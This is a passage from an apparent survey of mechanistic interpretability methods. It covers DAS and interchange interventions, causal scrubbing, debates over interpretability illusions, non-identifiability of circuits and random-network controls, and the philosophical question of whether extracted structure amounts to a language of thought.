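Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted it to answer "yes" only if an amount was within a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and it was right 85% of the time. They extended DAS to also learn the size of the subspace, and compared four algorithms that solve the task.

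| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

Some swaps are especially informative because copying the source's answer couldn't produce the expected result. Suppose the range is 2 to 6 dollars, the base amount is 1 dollar and the source amount is 8 dollars. The right answer to both prompts is "no". If we copy only "above the lower limit" from the source, the base run should treat its amount as above the lower limit and below the upper one, and answer "yes".

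The subspaces also worked on prompts unlike those used to find them. A rotation learned for the range 5.49 to 8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 0.83 when the prompt had irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

As a control, Wu and colleagues searched an untrained model of the same size. The highest IIA was 0.69, about what they would get by always predicting the most common answer, and the IIA fell to zero when they changed the prompts. This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the amount against the limits, at least compared with the other two proposals, though it can't rule out algorithms that nobody proposed.

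Researchers still use the method in much the same form. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used learned subspaces to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, and concluded that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition.

### Resampling everything else

An interchange intervention leaves the rest of the network as it was in the base run, so it can miss other parts that matter. Chan and colleagues introduced a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as resampling activations in ways that should preserve the behaviour.

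Suppose our hypothesis is that one part of the adding network holds *a* + *b*, another holds *c*, and nothing else matters. For the input (1,2,3), we make three replacements:

- The first part gets its activation from an input where *a* + *b* is also 3, such as (0,3,8).
- The second part gets its activation from an input where *c* is also 3, such as (7,6,3).
- Every other part gets its activation from a random input.

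If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6. Suppose, however, that the second part carries only half of *c*, and the other half reaches the output through a third part we overlooked. Swapping *a* + *b* would still give the expected 12, because the third part would keep its value from the base run. Causal scrubbing might instead give the third part its activation from an input where *c* is 9, and the output would be 3 + 1.5 + 4.5 = 9 rather than 6.

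However, scrubbing can't reject a hypothesis for being too detailed. If we claimed that the first part holds *a* and *b* separately, we would only use replacements where both numbers match, and the output would still be 6. The hypothesis that every part depends on the whole input always passes. It therefore helps to use both tests. A swap checks that changing a variable changes the output as predicted, and scrubbing checks that the output stays the same when we change anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

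### Directions the network doesn't normally use

A search for a subspace that changes the output can find one that the network doesn't normally use for the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number *x* to its output. Its three hidden neurons hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

0·*h*₁ + 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

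The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden vectors are (1,0,1) and (5,0,5). Swapping *h*₃ correctly changes the output to 5. But we could also swap along the direction *v* = (0.71,0.71,0), halfway between the first two neurons, using

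*h*′ = *h*(base) + (*v*·*h*(source) − *v*·*h*(base))*v*

This adds (2,2,0) to the base vector and gives (3,2,1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 1, although neither neuron normally carries the signal. The first neuron supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second lets it change the output.

The vector (3,2,1) never occurs in an ordinary run because the second entry is always zero. Combining values copied from real runs may therefore create an activation the network would never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem more generally.

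MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names in the John and Mary task. They searched one MLP layer, which earlier researchers had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

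| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP layer, the disconnected part is the part that has no effect on the layer's output. For the residual stream, it is the part that the heads known to copy the name don't use in their queries.

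As in the toy network, most of the effect in the MLP layer depended on a component that can't influence the output by itself. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they could find a direction with an even stronger effect, so such a direction needn't reflect anything the layer has learned. The residual stream direction passed the same checks. The researchers recommend searching in the residual stream, which all earlier results at a token position must pass through, and testing more than a subspace's effect on the output.

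### Are these directions illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagreed with calling these directions illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they argue that the directions simply reflect how networks distribute information over neurons. A network's activations can have components that don't affect later layers, so even a good explanation may depend partly on one of these disconnected components.

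They give the toy network's third neuron as an example. Removing the disconnected part of (0,0,1) leaves (0,0.4,0.2), and a swap along this remainder changes the output only from 1 to 1.8. The test would therefore reject the one direction that everyone accepts. But this result depends on not rescaling the remainder to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both the third neuron and the misleading direction *v*, so the test can't distinguish them in this network. The example is therefore little evidence of how well the test works in GPT-2.

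Makelov and colleagues accept part of the objection. If we rotate the toy network's hidden space, the misleading direction can take the role of the third neuron, so calling only one of them real is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that the same rotation in a transformer would mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which seem to have different functions.

Wu and colleagues also reply that DAS had not produced a positive result in the MLP layer. The swap changed the model's answer to the predicted one only 4.2% of the time, which they would report as a failure. The percentages in the table can be large even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the model is choosing between two names and the probability of the correct one falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its preference for that name has halved. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts often contribute to one answer, so three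 parts with an effect this large would be enough to change it.

I think Wu and colleagues are right about this case, since anyone who used IIA would have rejected the MLP direction. But the toy network shows that a dormant pathway can produce a high IIA, so the recommendation to run further checks still seems sound. Wu and colleagues also repeated the search and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, so the two groups agree on where the information is.

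Makelov and colleagues found stronger effects when they learned a direction to replace one fact with another, such as making a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's group learned and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction fits the uninteresting algorithm "return the source's answer" and may not work for any other fact.

### Maps that do the algorithm's work

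DAS uses only rotations and reflections, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a network might encode a variable in some non-linear way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes every possible swap test on any network that meets five conditions:

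- The inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Every layer preserves all information about the input, so different inputs never have the same activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

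The second condition may sound demanding, but they show that it almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

The adding network shows why such a strong result is possible. If every input has its own activation vector, the map can identify the input from the vector. It can then put *a* + *b* in one entry and record the input in the others. After the swap, the first entry contains 9 and the others still encode (1,2,3). The reverse map only has to send this combination to an activation vector that makes the network output 12. Another map could do the same for *b* + *c* and get 15 from the same network. In both cases, the map performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

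The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps. On the task with four objects, linear maps did badly in the last hidden layer, but the non-linear ones were nearly perfect in all three layers. The non-linear maps also reached an IIA above 80% on an untrained network. They still failed to match the algorithm that stores only the first object, where IIA stayed at about 50%, probably because the map wasn't powerful enough.

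The researchers then tested Pythia language models on a version of the John and Mary task. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order in both halves of the text. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, though less accurately, and they reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

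A perfect IIA with a flexible map is therefore no evidence that a network uses the algorithm. The map may have learned the task itself, as a powerful probe can, and intervening through that map doesn't rule this out.

### What could justify a simpler map?

The obvious fix is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance during training, while the IIA of the most powerful non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. This makes the linear results look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify this intuition. The IIA of linear maps was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

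One recommendation is to use linear maps if there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. The case for this is partly empirical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. Variables arranged on a circle aren't counterexamples, because a circle fits inside a two-dimensional subspace, which DAS can swap as a whole. But most searches have assumed linear encoding, so the lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence than it seems.

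The architecture is another reason to look for variables in linear subspaces. Apart from rescaling, attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so the next layer can directly read a variable that has its own linear subspace. A complicated non-linear map used to find the variable may perform a computation that the network never does. The network could still use some non-linear encodings, since an MLP can combine several directions non-linearly after reading them.

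Linear maps can still find structure in a random network if it is large enough. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks on the four-object task, IIA stayed at chance for small hidden layers but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-entry input.

Testing on new kinds of input is a useful check for any map, linear or not. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on names that weren't used in training, its IIA was low. The maps that reached 100% had been tested on new sentences, but with names used in training. By contrast, the subspaces in Alpaca kept working for a new price range and a new answer format. This makes it much less likely that the map merely learned the answers, though it doesn't prove that Alpaca uses the proposed algorithm.

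Even with these precautions, more than one algorithm may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found several algorithms with an IIA of 1 on the same tiny network.

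## Checking extracted structure against rivals and chance

An extracted circuit, feature or algorithm is an inference from a limited number of runs of a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test it like any other statistical inference, by checking whether a different explanation would pass the same tests and whether the method would find just as much structure where none exists. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

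### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine its value. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is so small that they could list every possible circuit.

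They ran each circuit with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then tried to assign every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found an average of 536 ways to do this per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. A program can compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and they counted 56 such formulas of limited depth. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 placements in the network, counting both algorithms, that reached an IIA of 1. Each algorithm had at least one.

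These totals overstate the variety, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed, which is stronger evidence of variety.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are trained to do far more than compute XOR, so these counts may not apply to them.

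### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of how rival explanations arise. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is A OR B. To test a circuit, we set every unit outside it to 0.

| Test | Network's output | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
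| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, but set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, but set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the first two tests. If we prefer the smallest circuit, we reject the one with both units, which is the only complete description, and have no reason to choose between A and B. Only the circuit with both units passes the last two tests. A circuit without B, for example, can't respond when we set B to 1. This works because we know where the two pathways are, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

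*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that searches that remove one unit at a time can miss the smallest circuit. In its example, three units hold ReLU(*x*), ReLU(*x*) and *x*. The output is the first minus the second plus the third, which equals *x* for inputs between 0 and 1. Removing any single unit changes the output to 0 or 2*x*, so the search keeps all three, although either the first or the third would be enough by itself.

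Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires, using smaller models and two-step questions like the riddle, whose first step gives Simba and second gives Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the activations of the neurons in each subset with their activations from a question about the first step alone.

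The full group of neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions. On 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common each did the same. For the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest successful subset had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. "These 12 neurons" is therefore a poor description of what the model needs. The subsets aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, though. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so a subset may succeed simply because its combined effect is large enough.

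### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about circuits that differ. Both measure the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both. If two 100-edge circuits share 50 edges, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to find circuits for copying (given A B C D … A B C, the model should predict D), varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. Five Pythia models, five sets of tokens and three repetitions gave 75 circuits. Circuits for tokens of different frequency overlapped by 37 to 76%, depending on the model. Repeating the search with new tokens of the same frequency gave an overlap only one to three percentage points higher, so the differences between circuits are weak evidence that rare and common tokens use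 different mechanisms.

The differences hardly affected what the circuits did. Edges found for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81 to 97% as much as on their own range. When the researchers swapped activations between runs on rare and common tokens, the output of the four larger models followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, about as often as with swaps within one range.

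They then checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms when these existed. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on the first token. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analysis while keeping the model, GPT-2 Small, and the John and Mary task fixed. It combined different edge-scoring methods, ablations, corrupted prompts, metrics, size thresholds, prompt wordings and random seeds, all taken from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

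Mahale also translated each circuit into a simple statement of where the behaviour is located and how widely it is spread. The statements for two circuits differed 73% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is located in early layers, and the next most common was that it is located in late ones.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 Small |
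| Main task | Copying a sequence | Naming the right person |
| What varied | Frequency of the tokens | Choices in the analysis |
| Search method | Mainly ACDC | Several gradient-based methods |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the model's, except in the smallest model | About 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Test of shared function | Transfer to other inputs, and swapped activations | Whether circuits are right on the same examples |

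Mahale's circuits were right or wrong together on 60% of examples. Some of this agreement would occur by chance: two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of examples. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was 0.015 for these circuits. Mahale concludes that they are not functionally interchangeable.

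This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. About a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 edges, and circuits this small were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. Two circuits that both fail at the task will disagree whatever the model does. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest and most accurate circuits, so poor circuits don't explain all the disagreement. But those larger, more accurate circuits make few errors, and which examples they get wrong may depend on how the researcher replaced the missing edges.

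The same correction weakens the Pythia study's finding that circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples. The study's swaps are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the extracted circuits. Together, the studies make a good case that a single published circuit reflects choices in the analysis, but they don't establish that the model has many separate mechanisms.

Mahale's circuits do contain some information. When the statement covered only location and only circuits of the same size were compared, pairs disagreed 27% of the time, versus 38% for random circuits.

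### How the ablation changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness score can depend on whether researchers set the activations outside it to zero, replace them with averages over many inputs, or resample them from another input.

Yavuz found a case where this choice reverses the conclusion. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing their activations with values from other questions changed almost nothing. The typical activation was 2.53 in size and differed from its average by only 0.12, so the neurons supplied nearly the same signal whatever the question. The model depends on that signal, but there is no evidence that it contains information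 about any particular capital.

In the Pythia study's 410-million-parameter model, adding the edges specific to one frequency range to a shared core raised accuracy by 45 percentage points when activations outside the circuit were resampled, 36 when they were replaced with averages and 0.1 when they were replaced with zeros. Many studies also keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. This rule raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 to 85 points, so a circuit can look faithful because of edges it doesn't include.

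Agreeing on one standard ablation would not solve the problem. In Mahale's experiment, the ablation and corrupted prompts affected circuit size most, but the metric had the most effect on the final statement. Even when the metric was held constant, 59% of pairs still disagreed.

### Looking for structure in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds equally good structure there can't be measuring what training produced. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each of 100 entries from each SAE, then used the description to identify the tokens on which that entry was active.

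In many settings, especially in the larger models, descriptions of entries from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The scores were still informative, because they fell to about chance when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. A plausible explanation is that text already has structure that SAEs can find, because most words and topics are rare, and that a random network largely preserves that structure.

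Other measurements do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Entries from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features. Earlier studies also found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and in transformers trained on chess. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust a high average description score, but not to dismiss every SAE feature. It adds to the concern that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn different entries.

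*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. We apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and count the copies that score at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches.

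Running this test with 100 random copies of BERT changed the interpretation of some standard probes. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on the random copies. This makes sense because a random network still preserves much of the information about which words a review contains. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

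A network can fail the test and still contain the information, because the test measures what the trained layers add, and much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token vectors. The choice of random network therefore matters. When testing for the locations of places, the researchers kept the token vectors of a small Pythia model and randomised only its layers. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

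A control task randomises the labels, but a method can also be checked by comparing its results on the trained network with its results on a network with random weights. The tree probe on BERT and the board probe on Othello-GPT pass this second check. The flexible non-linear maps used to test for causal abstraction fail it.

### Living with several explanations

One response is to accept that several explanations may fit and require only that an explanation help people predict and control the network's behaviour. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds. This is reasonable if the tests match the intended use. In the two-pathway network, the explanation "A produces the output" correctly predicts every output when the network runs normally. But an engineer who relied on it and set A to 0 to stop the network from outputting 1 would see no change,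 because B still copies X.

Another response is to add tests that rule out more explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers specify which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can reduce the number that do but can't increase it. Allowing fewer kinds of explanation also reduces the number, but that restriction is an assumption, not a finding. The Alpaca experiment, for instance, compared only four algorithms. If several explanations remain, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

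We can also stop treating every difference between explanations as important. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without identifying what it is:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation the same.
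2. Measure how well a linear map can translate one set of activations into another, and check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
3. Repeat this *n* times and count how often the variant is closer, which gives a number *s* between 0 and 2*n*. The score, called congruity, is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer about half the time. With ten repetitions, a count of 10 out of 20 gives a score of 1, and 20 out of 20 gives a score of 0.

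Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks from each. Scores were high between networks with the same program, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On the John and Mary task, average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families but 0.13 between them, which matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

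The approach suits the Pythia copying results, where many circuits seem to belong to one mechanism. But the original problem remains, because making the variants requires knowing which parts are outside the circuit. For the language models, Sun and Toneva got this information from published circuits. The answer also depends on how detailed the interpretation is. If it covers only a network's outputs, all networks that solve the task share it.

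### Questions to ask of a published extraction

- Which inputs and which behaviour does the claim cover?
- What rival explanations did the researchers test, and did they try an intervention on which the rivals would disagree?
- Does the same structure appear with new prompts, another seed and other reasonable settings? If not, do the different versions work on each other's inputs?
- Does the result hold under more than one ablation, with only the selected connections left intact?
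- How well did the method do on randomised copies of the network, and did those copies keep the trained token vectors?
- Did the explanation correctly predict the effect of a change that nobody had used to find it?

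## Whether extracted structure is a language or a description after the fact

Even if an extracted structure outperforms the alternatives and is absent from random networks, people can still disagree about what it is. The network might compute with symbols, or the symbols might be a convenient summary of vectors that work some other way.

Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that a language of thought needs representations made of parts, and operations that respond to how those parts are combined. The meaning of a complex representation must also depend on what its parts mean and how they are combined.

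Spreading a concept over many neurons doesn't give it parts in this sense, because the parts must have meanings of their own. Nor is it enough to assign a physical state to each expression. Fodor and Pylyshyn want a mapping that starts with the atomic symbols and reaches the rest by a rule, such as

F(P&Q) = R(F(P), F(Q))

F gives the physical state for an expression, and R combines two states in a fixed way. For (A&B)&C, we apply R twice, so the relation that joins A to B also joins A&B to C.

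Tensor product representations have rules of this kind, and they allow operations that depend on form. In the earlier toy encoding, "cats chase dogs" was [1, 1; 1, −1], with (1,1) for the subject role and (1,−1) for the object role. Reversing the sign of the second column turns each role vector into the other and gives [1, −1; 1, 1], the encoding of "dogs chase cats". This operation swaps the subject and object, whatever the nouns are, without extracting either one.

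The evidence from trained networks doesn't show this much. McCoy and colleagues used only atomic fillers and roles, so they didn't test whether one rule covers nested structures. They also described finished vectors, not the operations that networks perform on them.

### Six properties to look for

*The Best Game in Town*, by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, offers a more detailed standard by listing six properties of a language of thought. They think many of these, perhaps all, aren't strictly necessary. A format can be more or less language-like, and the properties should tend to occur together. Their evidence comes from people and animals, but extraction tools can test for the same properties in networks.

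**Discrete constituents.** We can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact, but in a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape. People seem to remember objects more like the sentence than the picture, since they can forget an object's colour without forgetting its orientation. Constituent surgery tests a network for discrete constituents by replacing one element and checking that the others survive, and it usually succeeded in GPT-OSS.

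Under **role-filler independence**, John is the same element in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it. Role-filler analysis can test this on pairs of roles and fillers left out of the fit. Most networks passed, but GPT-OSS failed on arithmetic.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues nevertheless say that tensor products sacrifice this property, because the original elements don't keep their identity. In the toy encoding, the vector for *cats* is (1,0), but the word contributes [1, 1; 0, 0] as a subject and [1, −1; 0, 0] as an object. Unbinding recovers (1,0) from both. The disagreement is about whether a constituent must appear in the same form each time or only be recoverable by the same kind of procedure. Fodor and Pylyshyn require the same form. Recoverability seems enough for explaining what a network does, since a later layer can unbind a role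 by multiplying by a matrix.

In **predicate-argument structure**, a predicate such as "is tall" applies to an argument such as Mary to give something true or false. The representation itself must have separate parts for the predicate and the argument. A single neuron that is active whenever John smokes could express "John smokes" without having any parts, so a successful truth probe isn't evidence of predicate-argument structure.

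A better test is to look for the parts of a statement and then for what binds them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes how Feng and colleagues did this. They trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name went with which country. Together the probes produced a list of statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). This is promising evidence of predicate-argument structure, but the method covers only the kinds of statement that the researchers specified in advance.

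A logical operator such as "not" should be the same element whatever it negates. A system with "or" and "not" can infer B from "A or B" and "not A", even if A and B have no internal structure. Researchers could use interchange interventions to test whether "not" is the same element across topics. They would find a subspace for negation in sentences about the weather, then check whether swapping its values also reverses the meaning of sentences about geography.

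The role-filler results are only weak evidence that the extracted structure is a language. GPT-OSS's syllogisms contained words such as "no" and "some", and the equation reproduced the vectors well enough to preserve the model's answers. But an equation can encode where "no" occurs without showing that "no" works as an operator.

**Inferential promiscuity** requires a representation to be available for many kinds of inference, automatically and without the help of natural language. One test is to edit a fact in the model and ask questions that depend on it in different ways. Chalmers discusses experiments in which researchers changed a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edited fact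 was available for some inferences but not others, though the edit may have missed another place where the model stored the original fact.

A symbol can be abstract, so a symbol for a bottle needn't specify any shape or colour. Features from sparse autoencoders can help test for this kind of abstraction, since we can check whether one feature responds to very different presentations of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to both text and pictures. It also responded to some other bridges, so its content was less precise than its label.

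These findings come from different models and tasks, so they don't show whether the six properties occur together in any one network. GPT-OSS comes closest, but the evidence there is mainly for the first two. It's also unclear how much the properties would prove. One of the 30 commentaries published with *The best game in town* (2022) raises the question in its title of whether evidence of language-like properties is evidence of a language-of-thought architecture.

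### Could we find the same structure in a rock?

Some philosophers have argued that attributing a computation to a physical system is trivial, because with a suitable mapping almost any system can be interpreted as performing any computation. Hilary Putnam gave a version of this argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988).

When the odd-or-even machine from earlier reads 1, 0, 1, its states are *odd*, *odd*, *even*. A rock in the sun warms from 20.0 to 20.1 to 20.2 degrees. If we map the first two temperatures to *odd* and the last to *even*, the rock has gone through the machine's states in the right order. With a different mapping, the same warming would count as running a different program.

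John Searle said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. He concluded that computation is something an observer assigns to a system rather than a physical property of it.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers replied that such mappings cover only what actually happened. The machine's table also specifies that it would have moved to *even* if the second symbol had been 1, and nothing about the rock corresponds to this. To implement the machine, a system must make the right transition from every state on every input, including inputs that never occur.

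Chalmers found that this requirement isn't quite enough, because a system needs only a clock and a dial to implement any finite automaton that takes no input. He therefore described computations whose states have several parts, and required each part to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. The system's transitions must also depend on these parts in the way the computation specifies.

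Interchange interventions test counterfactuals of this kind by putting a network into combinations of states that an ordinary run wouldn't produce. A rock would fail these tests, but the non-linear mapping result shows that a sufficiently flexible map can make very different algorithms pass them. Counterfactuals are therefore convincing only if we also restrict the map. Chalmers's parts and Fodor and Pylyshyn's recursive rule both do this by preventing an observer from giving every whole state its own unrelated interpretation.

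Kolen objected that the automaton extracted from a network depends on how the observer divides the network's states into regions. Putnam and Searle made a much broader and less practical argument, that even an ordinary object such as a rock can be described as implementing almost any computation. Their argument seems wrong about networks that pass well-designed intervention tests. But such a network can still compute more than one thing, so rejecting their argument doesn't establish a single correct explanation.

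### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett proposed a position between treating symbols as parts of the machinery and treating them as mere descriptions. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list of the data. The description can contain errors, as long as the description and its corrections together are still shorter than the list.

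For example, suppose a string of 1,000 binary digits alternates between 0 and 1 except in ten places. We can describe it by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. Each exception takes about 10 bits to locate, so the list takes about 100 bits, compared with 1,000 for the full string. If half the digits broke the rule, listing the exceptions would save nothing, and the pattern wouldn't be real in Dennett's sense.

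By this standard, many of the extracted structures are real. A three-line program that predicts a small transformer's answers on nearly all inputs is far shorter than a list of those answers. Role-filler equations also shorten the description, because they reuse one vector for *cats* in every position. An automaton that grows by thousands of states and still makes errors shortens it much less.

Two different patterns can fit the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other more complicated with fewer. Dennett doesn't think there has to be a further fact about which is correct. His view suits cases where several explanations of a network pass every test, but accepting it means abandoning a question that more interventions might answer.

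Dennett's standard is also weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, because a pattern can be real in a network's behaviour even if nothing inside the network has the same structure. Someone can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, although no line of its code represents this goal. So if an extracted structure is a real pattern, observers didn't invent it, but the network may still not use it as a language.

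### Eliminating, implementing or approaching symbols

McCoy and colleagues describe three positions on how neural networks relate to symbols. One group, the eliminativists, who include Rumelhart, Hinton and McClelland in their 1980s work, think successful networks allow us to drop symbols from theories of cognition. A later statement of this view calls symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading".

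Implementationalists hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. Fodor and Pylyshyn took this position, as did Gary Marcus in the 1990s. On this view, neurons relate to thoughts roughly as transistors relate to a program. We would need to study the neurons to learn how the program runs, but the program explains the behaviour.

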